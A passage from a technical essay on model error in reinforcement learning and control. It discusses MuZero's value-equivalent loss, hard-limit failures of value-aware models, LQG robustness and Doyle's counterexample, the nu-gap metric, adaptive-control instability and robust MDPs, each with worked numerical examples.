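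The best-known agent with a model of this kind is DeepMind's MuZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level. It converts what it observes into an internal state and applies its model repeatedly to predict the results of a sequence of actions. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, set out its loss, which adds up three errors for each predicted step:

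- Reward error compares the predicted reward with the reward the agent received.
- Policy error compares the predicted action probabilities with how often the agent's search tried each action.
- Value error compares the predicted value with the target r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿv, where the r's are the next n real rewards and v is the search's own estimate of the value after them.

The loss has no term comparing the predicted state with the next observation, so the model can discard anything that doesn't help it predict rewards, actions and values. Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, reducing this loss reduces an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence.

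### A model that is always wrong and decides perfectly

In *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Modhe, Kamath and colleagues point out that likelihood training penalises a model for predicting the wrong state even when it has the same value as the state that occurs, while value-aware training treats the two states as the same.

Suppose a delivery robot can accept a parcel or decline it. Declining earns 5. If the robot accepts, it enters corridor A on the next step and earns 10 for the delivery. The same delivery through corridor B would also have earned 10. The robot's model always predicts corridor B.

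The predicted and true outcomes never overlap, so the model's total variation error is 1, the maximum, and the recorded trips have zero likelihood under the model. But with γ = 0.9, accepting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 both in the model and in reality, so the robot rightly accepts. The value-aware loss is (10 − 10)² = 0.

Now suppose corridor A runs past a children's ward, and each trip through it does harm worth 8. Accepting is truly worth 0.9 × (10 − 8) = 1.8, so the robot should decline. Giving its planner the exact harm value for corridor A doesn't help, because the model never predicts that the robot will be there. The robot still values accepting at 9, so it accepts and ends up 3.2 worse off than if it had declined.

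Retraining on the new values would reveal the mistake, because the value-aware loss would now be (10 − 2)² = 64. But if "stay out of corridor A" is a hard limit, stated separately from the reward, both corridors are still worth 10 and the loss is still zero, so further training will not correct the model. The model predicts that the chance of breaking the limit is 0 when the true chance is 1, so a safety filter that relied on it would approve every trip.

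The choice of policies matters in the same way. Suppose corridor A has no harmful effects but contains a shortcut worth 20, which the robot's current policy never takes. Under that policy the corridors are equally valuable, so the loss is again zero. Under a better policy, accepting the parcel would be worth 18, but the model's estimate is 9, so the robot would turn it down for any alternative worth between 9 and 18.

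Value equivalence therefore holds only for the stated rewards and policies. An engineer who wants to enforce a hard limit with such a model must include the limit in what the model learns. One way is to add a function that equals 1 in forbidden states and 0 elsewhere. In the example, this function averages 0 under the model and 1 in reality, so training would correct the error.

### What MuZero's model gets right

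He and colleagues tested how close MuZero comes to value equivalence. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander (a simulated landing task), and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. All three environments were deterministic, so they could compare the models' predictions with exact outcomes.

The models were not value equivalent even for the agents' own behaviour. They predicted total reward almost perfectly over short horizons, but the error grew as the horizon approached the five or ten steps that the models were trained to predict. He and colleagues then tested every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two games. The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence, the larger its model's error tended to be. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also gave very inaccurate values for the policies that the same agents followed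 later. This limits planning, because a search won't find a better policy if the model doesn't predict a higher value for it.

MuZero still plays well, partly because its search prioritizes actions using a policy prior, which is a network's prediction of the agent's usual choices. To test the model alone, the researchers gave all actions equal priority and replaced the learned value estimates with random rollouts in the model. The search then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and in Cart Pole it did far worse than the same search with the true rules. When they restored the prior, planning improved somewhat on the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

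The prior compensates for the model's errors by keeping the search near familiar actions, where the model is most accurate. Measurements in Cart Pole support this: trajectories simulated with the prior had smaller value errors than those simulated without it. MuZero's success is therefore evidence that the combination of model and prior works. An engineer who connects the model to a different planner loses the prior's protection.

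### Losses that remove rare failures

Randomness in the environment creates another problem for these objectives. Suppose that a machine's next state is worth 100 if it runs and 0 if it fails, and that it runs 90% of the time. Training can't compute the true average, so it compares the value of a state drawn from the model with the value of the state in the data. With a correct model, the two values differ 18% of the time. Each difference adds 100², or 10,000, to the loss, so the average loss is 1,800. With a model that never predicts failure, they differ only 10% of the time, and the average loss is 1,000. The loss is therefore lower for the model in which the machine never fails, however much data there is.

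Voelcker and colleagues prove that this is a general flaw. Apart from a constant, the sampled loss equals the intended loss plus the variance of the model's predicted values, so training makes the model too certain. They call such a loss uncalibrated, meaning that its minimum can be a wrong model even when the right one is available. Averaging more samples from the model reduces the bias, but with ten samples for each observation of the machine, the best-scoring model would still put the chance of failure too low, at 5.6%. They correct the loss by estimating the variance from two or more model samples and subtracting it.

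MuZero's loss has another problem when the model makes random predictions. The loss also trains the value estimates, and it compares the value of a sampled state with the outcome of a different state that could have occurred instead. Even with a perfect model, training on this loss alone would give the running machine and the failed machine the same value, 90. The variance correction doesn't fix this, so Voelcker and colleagues recommend using the corrected loss for the model and learning each state's value from what follows that state.

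In tests on 1,000 small random problems, the correction reliably gave the most accurate values unless the environment was deterministic. It clearly improved agents with a MuZero-style loss on three simulated humanoid tasks, but made less difference on four tasks with a simulated dog.

MuZero itself avoids the variance problem because its model predicts a single outcome. The paper proves that such a model can give correct average values even in a random environment, provided that states form a connected space and values vary continuously across it. The model can then predict a state whose value equals the average. If a robot has a 90% chance of ending up safe, worth 100, and a 10% chance of ending up at the bottom of a staircase, worth 0, the model may predict a position worth 90 in which the robot never ends up. That is enough for maximising average reward, but not for enforcing a hard limit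 on the chance of a fall, because the prediction doesn't include that chance.

### Good routes and bad detours

The taxi study by Vafa, Chen and colleagues shows a similar dependence on policies in networks not trained on values. Their network, which learned from shortest routes, navigated well enough when it chose its own turns but failed when random detours interrupted it.

The researchers also tried to reconstruct the street map implied by their networks' output, and the result looked little like Manhattan. Beckmann and colleagues object that such a reconstruction can't distinguish a bad map from a good map that the network uses badly. They altered the internal features of the network trained on random walks and established that it navigates with the accurate map they had found in it. Better knowledge of the streets would therefore not have fixed that network's errors, so it's worth finding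 out which part of a system is failing before retraining its model.

Changing the training objective can also help. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) found that networks trained on shortest routes coped better with detours when they learned to predict several upcoming steps together.

### When likelihood is the better choice

If the true model is among the candidates, then in well-behaved problems no other method makes smaller errors on average than maximum likelihood as data accumulate. This standard statistical result applies both to the model's parameters and to quantities calculated from them, such as values. A value-aware loss discards some of the information that likelihood uses, such as whether the robot entered corridor A or B.

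The case for value-aware training is strongest when every candidate model is wrong. Suppose the car owner drives 1,000, 1,800 or 2,500 kilometres a month, equally often, and a service pays for itself when the risk of driving on exceeds 8%. The model has to be a straight line.

| Monthly distance | True risk | Most accurate line | Line fitted to the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 4% | 1.3% | 3% |
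| 1,800 km | 4% | 9.7% | 7% |
| 2,500 km | 20% | 17.0% | 10.5% |

The line with the lowest squared error leads the owner to pay for needless services in the 1,800-kilometre months. The other line has twice the squared error but leads to the right decision every time. However, it puts the risk in the highest-mileage months at about half its true level, so anyone who reused it to check a hard limit on breakdowns would badly underestimate the risk.

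Grimm and colleagues prove that likelihood training can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available. They also restricted model complexity in experiments on two small grid-like tasks and a cart-pole task. Value-equivalent training generally led to better policies than likelihood training, especially under the tightest restrictions.

The advantage is smaller for large networks on standard robot simulations. Modhe and colleagues found that existing value-aware losses performed poorly there, as an earlier study had reported. One cause they identified was that the model kept changing during training while the value function used to evaluate it stayed the same. When they updated the value function during training too, their agents nearly matched those with likelihood-trained models on most tasks and beat them on some.

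Many recent agents combine the two approaches by adding a loss for predicting the next internal state. Voelcker and colleagues needed this extra loss to get more than trivial performance from Farahmand's loss on the humanoid tasks. They suggest that predicting more than rewards and values may help a model generalise when data are scarce, though they didn't test this.

In theory, an ideal Bayesian agent needs only one-step predictions. Wei and colleagues explain that the recorded transitions contain everything relevant to both the model and the policy, so the agent loses nothing by learning from them one at a time. But this agent also tracks its uncertainty about the model and plans with it, which is usually too hard to compute. The argument doesn't apply to an agent that plans as if its best estimate were true.

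Even for prediction alone, one-step likelihood may not be the best training objective. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe, 2026) compared objectives on 18 dynamical systems. Models trained on multi-step sequences, with a score less sensitive to extreme errors than likelihood, made better long-range predictions. The comparison did not measure decisions, so objective mismatch could still apply.

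A model of the whole state is safer for an agent whose rewards or limits may change, because the engineer can reuse it for questions nobody anticipated during training. Value-aware training makes more sense when the task is fixed and the model is too simple to capture everything.

### Many goals require an accurate model

The robot's model could confuse the corridors without making the robot fail because the robot had only one task. If the robot also had to reach corridor A on request, the same mistake would make it fail. More tasks mean more value functions to get right, so fewer models are good enough.

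The theorem by Richens and colleagues, that competence at enough multi-step goals requires a world model, is a related result. It holds however the agent was trained, and whether or not it has an explicit model. The agent receives goals that consist of up to n sub-goals in sequence. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer can then use the agent's choices to estimate the probability P of any transition, with an error of at most

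√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method has the agent choose between two incompatible goals, such as getting a certain result from an action at most ten times in 100 attempts or getting it more than ten times. A competent agent picks the likelier goal, so its choice indicates whether the probability of that result is above or below roughly 10%. Repeating the choice with different thresholds narrows the estimate. The theorem doesn't show that the agent plans with these probabilities.

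Suppose an agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on goals with up to 101 sub-goals. If a transition has a 10% probability, the error in the world model's estimate of that probability is at most 4.5 percentage points. For a repairable fault that has a 0.1% probability, the error can be as large as 0.47 points, nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent may act as if the fault never occurs. To guarantee an error of at most half the fault's probability, the agent would need the same success rate on goals with almost 9,000 sub-goals.

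The theorem assumes a finite number of states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that don't change. The agent must observe the full state and choose its actions deterministically. Every state must also be reachable from every other, which excludes permanent failure, so the theorem doesn't cover the irreversible harms that hard limits often exist to prevent.

The goals must also have more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for immediate goals without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. The requirement on success rates seems less strict in practice. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, but the researchers still recovered models with low average error. This error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the length of the longest goals the agents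 handled well on average.

### Testing a model for its intended use

A test has to begin with the decision the model will support. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the tests researchers use on world models for robots and similar agents, and finds that many don't support the claims based on them. A model that produces realistic video may still be a poor guide to action. In the review, one benchmark ranked models differently by video quality and by usefulness, and in another, video quality didn't reliably predict whether a robot could carry out the task shown.

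The evidence they ask for depends on the use:

| Use of the model | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing existing policies | Predicted results agree with real ones when each policy reacts to the model's own predictions | Realistic video |
| Planning | Plans succeed when carried out, and changing an action changes the prediction correctly | Plans that look plausible |
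| Training a new policy | The policy improves in reality, and its predicted value is close to its real value | A final success rate with no separate test of the model |

Testing whether a model responds correctly to actions requires knowing what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Recorded data can show this only if they include the alternative actions and no hidden factor influenced both the choice and the outcome, as the rattle did in the car owner's logbook. Otherwise, the tester has to return the environment to the same state and try the other action. Models trained on videos of people are even harder to test, because another program has to infer the people's actions, and its errors mix with the model's.

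When a model is used to train a new policy, the most informative test is the exploitability gap, which is the predicted value of a policy optimised against the model minus its real value. This directly measures how far the optimiser has exploited the model's errors. About a dozen of the roughly forty decision-related papers in the review checked whether a model ranked existing policies correctly, but Yu and colleagues found essentially none that reported the exploitability gap. Ranking existing policies well, as RoboWorld did, gives little assurance about a policy optimised against the model.

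Hard limits need a separate test. As long as corridor A carries no penalty, the delivery robot's model would rank policies perfectly and have no exploitability gap. To reveal the model's error, the tester would have to count how often it predicts corridor A when the robot really goes there. If a model correctly predicts all of 300 independent violations, the tester can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of violations of that kind. Those 300 cases should resemble the ones that the deployed policy will produce. When real violations would be dangerous, the tester has to stage them with props or in a trusted simulator.

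## When feedback corrects a wrong model

The simulation lemma multiplies a one-step error by the square of the horizon because it covers policies that never correct the effects of earlier errors. Many controllers use new measurements to correct them. A thermostat with a poor model of the house may heat a room too little, but it measures the shortfall a minute later and heats some more. Control engineers have worked out how much model error such feedback can correct, mainly for linear systems, where they can calculate the effect of an error exactly.

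### A controller that looks again at every step

Suppose x is the difference between a room's temperature and its target, and

next x = a·x + u + noise,

where u is the controller's action and the noise is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The controller has to keep x close to 0, and actions cost nothing. The best action is then u = −a·x, which cancels everything except the noise. Under certainty equivalence, the controller uses its estimate â in place of a, so

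next x = d·x + noise, with d = a − â.

Each disturbance now shrinks by a factor of d at every step instead of vanishing at once, so the variance of x is 1 + d² + d⁴ + … = 1/(1 − d²).

| Error d | Extra variance | Chance that x is more than 4 from the target, relative to a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.09 times |
| 0.2 | 4% | 1.4 times |
| 0.5 | 33% | 8 times |
| 0.9 | 426% | 1,300 times |

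At d = 1 the disturbances never shrink, and the variance grows without limit.

The size of a itself makes no difference. With a = 1.2, an uncorrected deviation grows by 20% a step, or 38-fold in 20 steps. A model with â = 1.1 predicts less than 7-fold growth over the same period, so it is a poor simulator. But the controller built on it has only 1% more variance than the best possible one, because it predicts only one step ahead, acts, and then measures again.

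For small errors the extra variance is roughly d², so halving the error cuts the extra variance to a quarter. Variance changes smoothly around its minimum at the best controller, so a small deviation from that controller barely raises it. An error of 0.5 looks tolerable if only average performance matters, but it makes violating a hard limit eight times as likely, as the last column shows.

### An action that works backwards

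The controller may also be wrong about what its action does. Suppose the true system is

next x = a·x + b·u + noise,

and the controller knows a but believes that b is 1. It still chooses u = −a·x, so the next state is a(1 − b)·x plus noise. With a = 1.2, the system stays stable for any b between 0.17 and 1.83. The action can be 80% weaker or stronger than the controller believes, and feedback will still bring the deviation under control.

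If b is −1, however, the next state is 2.4·x, and a deviation of 1 grows to more than 6,000 in ten steps. Each correction makes the deviation larger, which leads to a larger correction. Drivers have a similar problem when they first reverse with a trailer, because it swings the opposite way to the one they expect. The controller can even destabilize a system that is stable without it. With a = 0.8, deviations die out without control, but they grow by 60% a step if the controller has the wrong sign for b.

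When an action has a weak effect, a small error in the model can reverse the effect's sign. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) use a similar case in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* to show that no single error tolerance works for all systems. They compare two systems with a = 1, one with a tiny positive b and the other with b = 0. The systems are almost identical, but no controller can stabilise the second.

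### Trusting the estimate or allowing for its error

Real actions use energy, cost money or cause wear. The linear quadratic regulator is the standard problem that accounts for this. The state x and action u can be vectors, and the next state is A·x + B·u plus noise, for some matrices A and B. The controller minimises the long-run average of a quadratic cost on deviations and actions. If the engineer knows A and B, a standard equation gives the best controller, which multiplies the state by a fixed matrix.

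Suppose the engineer has only estimates, each off by at most η. Mania and colleagues prove that if η is small enough, certainty equivalence costs at most C·η² more than the best controller, where C depends on the system. Dean, Mania and colleagues had earlier studied a more cautious design in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2017). They fit a model, estimate how wrong it could be, and choose a controller that is sure to stabilise every system within that distance of the model. Their bound on the extra cost is proportional to η. Dividing η by ten therefore divides this bound by ten and the bound for certainty equivalence by a hundred.

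That result holds only when η is small enough. Mania and colleagues stress that η must be much smaller to guarantee that certainty equivalence stabilises the system at all. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where it fails to do so. The true a is 1.05, b is 1, and the cost at each step is x² + 1,000u². With an estimate of 1.01 for a, the certainty-equivalent controller sets u = −0.0424·x. In the model, this shrinks deviations by about 3% a step. In the true system, they grow by a factor of 1.05 − 0.0424 = 1.0076 a step and double about every 90 steps.

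When actions carried no penalty, an error of 0.04 added less than 0.2% to the variance. The same error makes the controller fail here because the high penalty on actions leads it to do little more than is necessary according to its model. Penalizing actions therefore makes the controller more dependent on its model.

The guarantee is also far stricter than the system requires. A general theorem that Fujinami and colleagues apply to this example certifies stability only for errors up to about 2 × 10⁻¹³. Solving the equations directly shows that the system remains stable when the estimate is too low by up to 0.034.

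A cautious engineer could design for the highest plausible value of a. This performs poorly mainly when the engineer knows very little about a. Fujinami and colleagues note that the controller designed for a = 1.8 stabilises every system with a between 0.3 and 1.8. But if the true value is 1.05, that controller's average cost is about 14 times the minimum. If data lower the highest plausible value to 1.06, the controller designed for that value has an average cost only 2% above the minimum.

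### Choosing between the two

Dean and colleagues compared the approaches on a simulated system with three weakly linked, slightly unstable state variables. They repeated the experiment 100 times, each time fitting a model to six-step test runs. With 60 test runs, certainty equivalence stabilised the true system in only about 80 of the 100 repetitions. It often beat the cautious designs in those repetitions, but in the rest the user had no warning from the calculation that it would fail. The cautious method has no solution if the uncertainty is too large, so the engineer knows to collect more data.

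They also tried a hybrid, which minimises the cost predicted by the best-estimate model but accepts only controllers guaranteed to stabilise every plausible system. It did nearly ten times better than their main cautious design. Mania and colleagues explain that once the model is accurate, the stability requirement no longer rules out the certainty-equivalent controller, so the hybrid chooses it. An engineer who uses the hybrid doesn't have to decide in advance whether the model is good enough to trust.

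The hybrid needs a reliable estimate of the model's error. Dean and colleagues obtained one by simulating new data from the fitted model, refitting the model to that data, and measuring how much the estimates varied. The result was typically about twice the true error, and overestimating the error is safer than underestimating it.

Newer work suggests that the original comparison of rates overstated how much performance caution sacrifices. Fujinami and colleagues prove that, for a different cautious design, the performance loss shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of experiments. Certainty equivalence achieves the same rate, while the bound by Dean and colleagues shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. The cautious design still has a worse constant, which Fujinami and colleagues suspect is unavoidable. They also analyse domain randomization, a popular robotics method that picks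 the controller with the best average performance over many plausible models. With a suitable choice of models, it matches certainty equivalence when data are plentiful. In their simulations, it also stabilised the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence needed, but they couldn't prove that it always would.

For linear systems, certainty equivalence is a good choice once the model error is well below what the system tolerates. Until then, the engineer should require a controller that stabilizes every plausible model. But all these results assume that the true system is linear and has the same state variables as the model. The estimated error measures how far the entries of A and B may be off, but it doesn't account for a state variable missing from the model.

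### How much error a regulator tolerates

Engineers use two margins to describe how much model error a controller can tolerate. The gain margin is the range of factors by which an action's real effect can differ from its modelled effect before the system becomes unstable. The phase margin is how much the real lag can exceed the modelled lag before the system becomes unstable, expressed as an angle, with 360 degrees for one full cycle of an oscillation.

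For the linear quadratic regulator in continuous time, both margins are large. Tsitsiklis and Athans (1983), in *Guaranteed Robustness Properties of Multivariable, Nonlinear, Stochastic Optimal Regulators*, recall that the regulator remains stable if the effect of its actions is multiplied by any number above one half, or if its actions lag by up to 60 degrees. The gain has no upper limit because the controller reacts continuously and never overshoots between measurements. The room controller had an upper limit, at b = 1.83, because it acted only once per step.

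Tsitsiklis and Athans extend both margins to nonlinear systems in which the action enters linearly and has a quadratic cost. A steeper cost on large actions reduces the tolerance. If the cost grows with the fourth power of the action, their condition guarantees stability only for gains above three quarters.

A controller with a phase margin of 60 degrees can also be one that tolerates only a very short delay. It tolerates one second of delay if it reacts mainly to oscillations that take six seconds, but only one millisecond if they take six milliseconds. Tuning a controller to suppress deviations faster can therefore make it fragile even if its phase margin stays the same, because an unmodelled delay in a motor or a network connection doesn't get any shorter.

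The margins also cover only errors in what the action does, and they hold only if the controller can measure every state variable.

### Doyle's counterexample

When the controller can't measure the whole state, it has to estimate the rest. The standard method is a Kalman filter, which predicts the state with the model and then corrects the prediction with each noisy measurement. Feeding the filter's estimate to the linear quadratic regulator gives a linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) controller, which is optimal if the model is right. In 1978 John Doyle showed with a two-variable example that LQG controllers have no guaranteed margins.

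In Doyle's system, x₁ changes at the rate x₁ + x₂ and x₂ changes at the rate x₂ + m·u, with the same noise added to both rates. Here u is the control action and m is its true strength, which is set to 1 in the model. The controller measures only x₁, with further noise. The penalty on deviations, q, and the strength of the noise in the two rates, σ, determine the design. The regulator's gain is f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the filter's gain is g = 2 + √(4 + σ).

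If the controller could measure both variables, the system would be stable whenever m is above 2/f. Since f is always more than 4, this limit is below one half, as the general result promises. With the filter, stability also requires

m < 1 + 1/(f·g).

As f and g are both above 4, the product is above 16, and the upper limit is always below 1.0625.

| Setting | Measured variables | Range of m that keeps the system stable |
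|---|---|---|
| q = 1 | Both | Above 0.47 |
| q = σ = 1 | x₁ only | 0.92 to 1.06 |
| q and σ about 100 million | x₁ only | Upper limit 1.00000001 |

In the second row, a motor 6% stronger than the model assumes is enough to destabilise the system. The filter estimates x₂ partly from the modelled effect of the last action, so a wrong m causes errors in both the estimate and the action.

Mania and colleagues prove that the extra cost of certainty equivalence is also proportional to η² for LQG controllers. As they explain, this is consistent with Doyle's result because their theorem applies only when η is below a threshold that depends on the system. Each of Doyle's designs has some margin, but q and σ can make it arbitrarily small, so there is no minimum margin that all systems share. An engineer can rely on a particular LQG controller only after calculating its margins.

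Engineers can often repair fragile designs. Doyle suggested designing the filter as if there were extra noise in the system. In the example with q = 1, suppose the engineer designs the filter for strong noise (σ = 1,000,000) that enters only where the action does. The system is then stable for m between 0.52 and 6.05. The filter tolerates more error in the model, but it is no longer optimal for the real noise, because it gives the model's predictions less weight and follows the noisy measurements more closely.

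Dean and colleagues' approach has a counterpart for this setting in *Sample Complexity of the Robust LQG Regulator with Coprime Factors Uncertainty* (2021), which bounds the amount of data that a cautious LQG design needs, including for unstable systems. The value-focused models of the previous section also work here under some conditions. In *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove that a model trained to predict only costs, not measurements, can lead to near-optimal control. Their proof assumes a system that settles down without control, which removes much of the danger in Doyle's example.

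### Why a good simulator can be a bad basis for control

Engineers often validate a model by feeding the same inputs to the model and the real system and comparing the outputs. An example from a textbook by Karl Johan Åström and Richard Murray shows why this is the wrong test for a model that will support feedback. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?* works through it with three systems, written here in control engineers' notation, where s stands for the rate of change:

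- 100/(s + 1): the output y changes at the rate −y + 100u. With a constant input of 1, it settles at 100.
- 100/(s − 1): the output changes at the rate y + 100u. With a constant input of 1, it grows for ever.
- 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²): the same as the first system, except that two short lags of 0.025 time units each delay the effect of the input.

Without feedback, the first and third systems look alike, while the second is obviously different. JuliaControl adds noise to the simulated output and finds that it would be very hard to tell whether the first or the third system produced the data.

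With unit feedback, the input is the target r minus the output y. The first system's output then changes at the rate −101y + 100r and the second's at −99y + 100r. Both settle within a small fraction of a time unit, at 0.99 and 1.01 times the target. The third system oscillates with growing amplitude. It is stable only if the feedback gain, which multiplies the difference between target and output, is below 0.84.

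An action has the same immediate effect in the first two systems, but their outputs would drift to different places if nobody intervened. Feedback intervenes continually, so only the immediate effect matters. In the third system, the output hardly responds at first, so the immediate effect is different. A controller that reacts strongly and fast keeps pushing during the lag, then has to reverse, and overshoots further each time.

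Frank (2018) concludes in *Control Theory Tutorial* that engineers need a measure of distance that reflects how systems behave inside a feedback loop. The most direct measure, the largest difference between two systems' responses to a sine wave of any frequency, does not reflect this behavior. It is 4.8 between the first and third systems and infinite between the first and second.

A better one is the ν-gap metric (pronounced "nu-gap"), which FBSwiki's *Robust Performance* also calls the Vinnicombe metric. For responses P₁ and P₂ at a given frequency, it calculates

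|P₁ − P₂| / (√(1 + |P₁|²) × √(1 + |P₂|²))

and takes the largest value over all frequencies. (If the two systems fail a further condition on their unstable behaviour, the gap is simply 1.) The denominator discounts differences at frequencies where both systems respond strongly, since feedback can suppress those. For a constant input, the formulas for the first two systems give responses of 100 and −100. The difference of 200 shrinks to 200/10,001, or 0.02, which is the largest value at any frequency. The gap between the first and third systems is 0.89.

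The gap has a matching stability margin. If a controller stabilises the model with a margin of k, it is guaranteed to stabilise every system whose gap from the model is smaller than k. For the first system with unit feedback, the margin is about 0.71, so the guarantee covers the second system but not the third. In fact, unit feedback stabilises the second system and fails to stabilise the third.

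### Errors with only a known size

Engineers need to know both systems to calculate a gap, but often they know only a limit on how large the error can be. The small-gain theorem covers this case by treating the error as a separate component in the loop and following a signal once around. The error and the rest of the loop each multiply the signal by at most some factor. If the product of these two factors is below 1 at every frequency, the signal dies out and the system is stable.

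LibreTexts' *Stability Robustness Analysis* gives the condition for an error stated as a fraction of the model's response:

|PK/(1 + PK)| × W < 1 at every frequency,

where P is the model, K is the controller and W is the limit on the fractional error. Suppose the model is the first system and the real one has the two lags. With unit feedback the product reaches 1.03, so the theorem gives no guarantee, and the real system is in fact unstable. With a feedback gain of 0.2, the product never exceeds 0.58, so stability is certain. JuliaControl reports that this gentler controller has a phase margin of 47 degrees and could be four times as strong before losing stability. The drawback is less accurate control. The output settles 5% below the target instead of 1%.

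Reducing the gain works because it makes the controller slower. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lectures on Dynamic Systems*, models are commonly accurate at low frequencies and get worse at high ones, where small effects the engineer left out become important. A slower controller depends mostly on the model's accuracy at low frequencies.

A model can fail the small-gain condition and still be safe to use. If the real system is 100/(s − 1), the fractional error for a constant input is 2 and the product is 1.98, above the theorem's limit of 1, even though unit feedback controls that system well. The condition is this strict because it must cover every error up to the stated size, including the most harmful. Papageorgiou and Lanzon (2006) measure distances between systems for several such descriptions of error. Their method uses a more general version of the theorem to limit the loss of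 performance as well as ensure stability.

### Controllers that learn while they act

Adaptive controllers correct their models as they run by adjusting their own settings in response to errors. By about 1980, researchers had proved that several such methods were stable, assuming that the real system had the same structure as the model. Charles Rohrs and colleagues then showed in simulations that a small departure from this assumption could make these methods unstable.

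In their best-known example, the controller is designed for a system of the form b/(s + a) with unknown a and b. The real system is 2/(s + 1) in series with a much faster component, 229/(s² + 30s + 229), whose effects die out in a fraction of a second. The assumed system is stable however strongly the controller reacts, so the stability proofs place no limit on the feedback gain, but the real system becomes unstable when the gain exceeds 17.

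A small, steady oscillation in the measured output is enough to push the gain past 17. The controller raises its gain according to the product of the output and the tracking error. The oscillation appears in both, so the product includes its square, which is never negative, and the gain creeps upwards. A second adjustable setting keeps the average output on target, so the controller seems to be working well until the gain passes 17.

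Rohrs and colleagues also found a faster way for the controller to fail. At about 16 radians per time unit, the real system lags by half a cycle, so the action has the opposite effect to the one the controller's model predicts. This is the same sign error as before, but confined to one frequency. If the target oscillates at that frequency, the controller adapts in the wrong direction.

In reply, Åström argued that the targets should vary enough, at frequencies where the model is good, to keep the estimates from drifting. Petros Ioannou and Petar Kokotović added a "leak" that continually pulls the settings back towards moderate values. Others used a dead zone, which stops adaptation when the error is small enough to be noise. These repairs can prevent the drift, but each requires knowledge that the adaptive controller was supposed to do without, such as a sensible range for the gain or a limit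 on the noise. The leak also causes some tracking error when the model is right.

Adjusting a model's parameters doesn't add a missing component. The model is still misspecified in the sense defined at the start, because every parameter setting gives a wrong model. The controller searches for the one that fits best, but its own growing reactions change which one that is.

### When feedback comes too late

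The room controller could tolerate errors in its model because it measured the result of an action at once, could always reverse that result, and measured everything that mattered. Many decisions outside such systems lack at least one of these conditions.

Suppose the controller in the room example estimates a as 1.2 but now sees the temperature k steps late. It uses its model to fill in the missing steps, then acts as before. If the estimate is too low, the system remains stable only if the error is less than 1/(1 + 1.2 + … + 1.2ᵏ).

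| Delay | Largest tolerable underestimate of a |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
| 1 step | 0.45 |
| 5 steps | 0.10 |
| 10 steps | 0.031 |
| 20 steps | 0.0044 |

When feedback arrives after a long delay, the controller depends on multi-step predictions, and their errors compound as they do in the simulation lemma. Lenders who learn years later whether a loan was a mistake face this problem, as do doctors who prescribe drugs whose side effects appear slowly.

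Even in simple physical systems, some deviations can't be reversed, because real actions have limited strength. If a = 1.2 and the action can't exceed 1 in either direction, the controller can't bring back a deviation larger than 5, however good its model is. Feedback corrects smaller deviations, but larger ones grow until something breaks. A linear model without limits on the action has no such threshold. Keeping the state away from the threshold requires planning ahead, for instance with robust predictive control. The machine that fails permanently once in a thousand steps is an extreme case, in which the error is first observed when the harm occurs.

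Feedback also can't correct errors that the sensors don't detect. Suppose the room's thermometer reads two degrees too low. With a = 1.2, the controller holds the room 2.4 degrees above the target on average, even if its model is perfect. Similarly, if the sensors on the delivery robot that passed the children's ward record only completed deliveries, the robot can observe the result of every trip and still never learn about the harm.

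An agent that lacks fast, reversible and complete feedback has to allow for model error before it acts, for example by planning for the worst case over a set of models.

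## Planning for the worst case over a set of models

An agent that can't rely on feedback can still allow for errors in its model by planning against many models at once. A robust MDP replaces the single transition model of an ordinary MDP with an uncertainty set, which is the set of models against which a plan has to perform well. The agent looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value:

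maximise over policies [the policy's lowest value under any model in the set].

Researchers describe this as a game in which the agent picks a policy and an imaginary opponent, called nature, then picks the model in which that policy does worst. Grand-Clément dates the first robust MDPs to 1973, and the field became active in the mid-2000s. The cautious controllers that Dean and colleagues designed for linear systems follow the same principle, but a robust MDP doesn't require linear dynamics.

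### From records to a guarantee

Suppose the car owner, who again can't hear the rattle, collects records from similar cars. Four of 80 months without a service ended in a breakdown, as did 15 of 750 months with a service. The estimated risk is therefore 5% for driving on and 2% for servicing, with 95% confidence intervals of about 0% to 10% and 1% to 3%. The owner's uncertainty set contains every model with risks in these ranges. It includes the true risks of 10% and 2%, though the first is at the edge of its range.

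To find the best policy, the owner solves the robust Bellman equation. For every state s,

V(s) = max over actions a of [r(s, a) + γ × lowest average of V(s′) under any model in the set].

The ordinary Bellman equation is the same except that it uses the average under one model. A broken car is worth less than a running one, so nature picks the highest risks, 10% and 3%. If B = −300 + 0.9V is the value of a broken car, the value V of a running car is the larger of

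- 100 + 0.9 × (0.90V + 0.10B), for driving on
- 80 + 0.9 × (0.97V + 0.03B), for servicing.

The solution is V = €700, and the owner services the car every month.

| Planning method | Policy | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | Never service | €828 | €670 |
| Worst case over the set | Always service | €700 | €733 |

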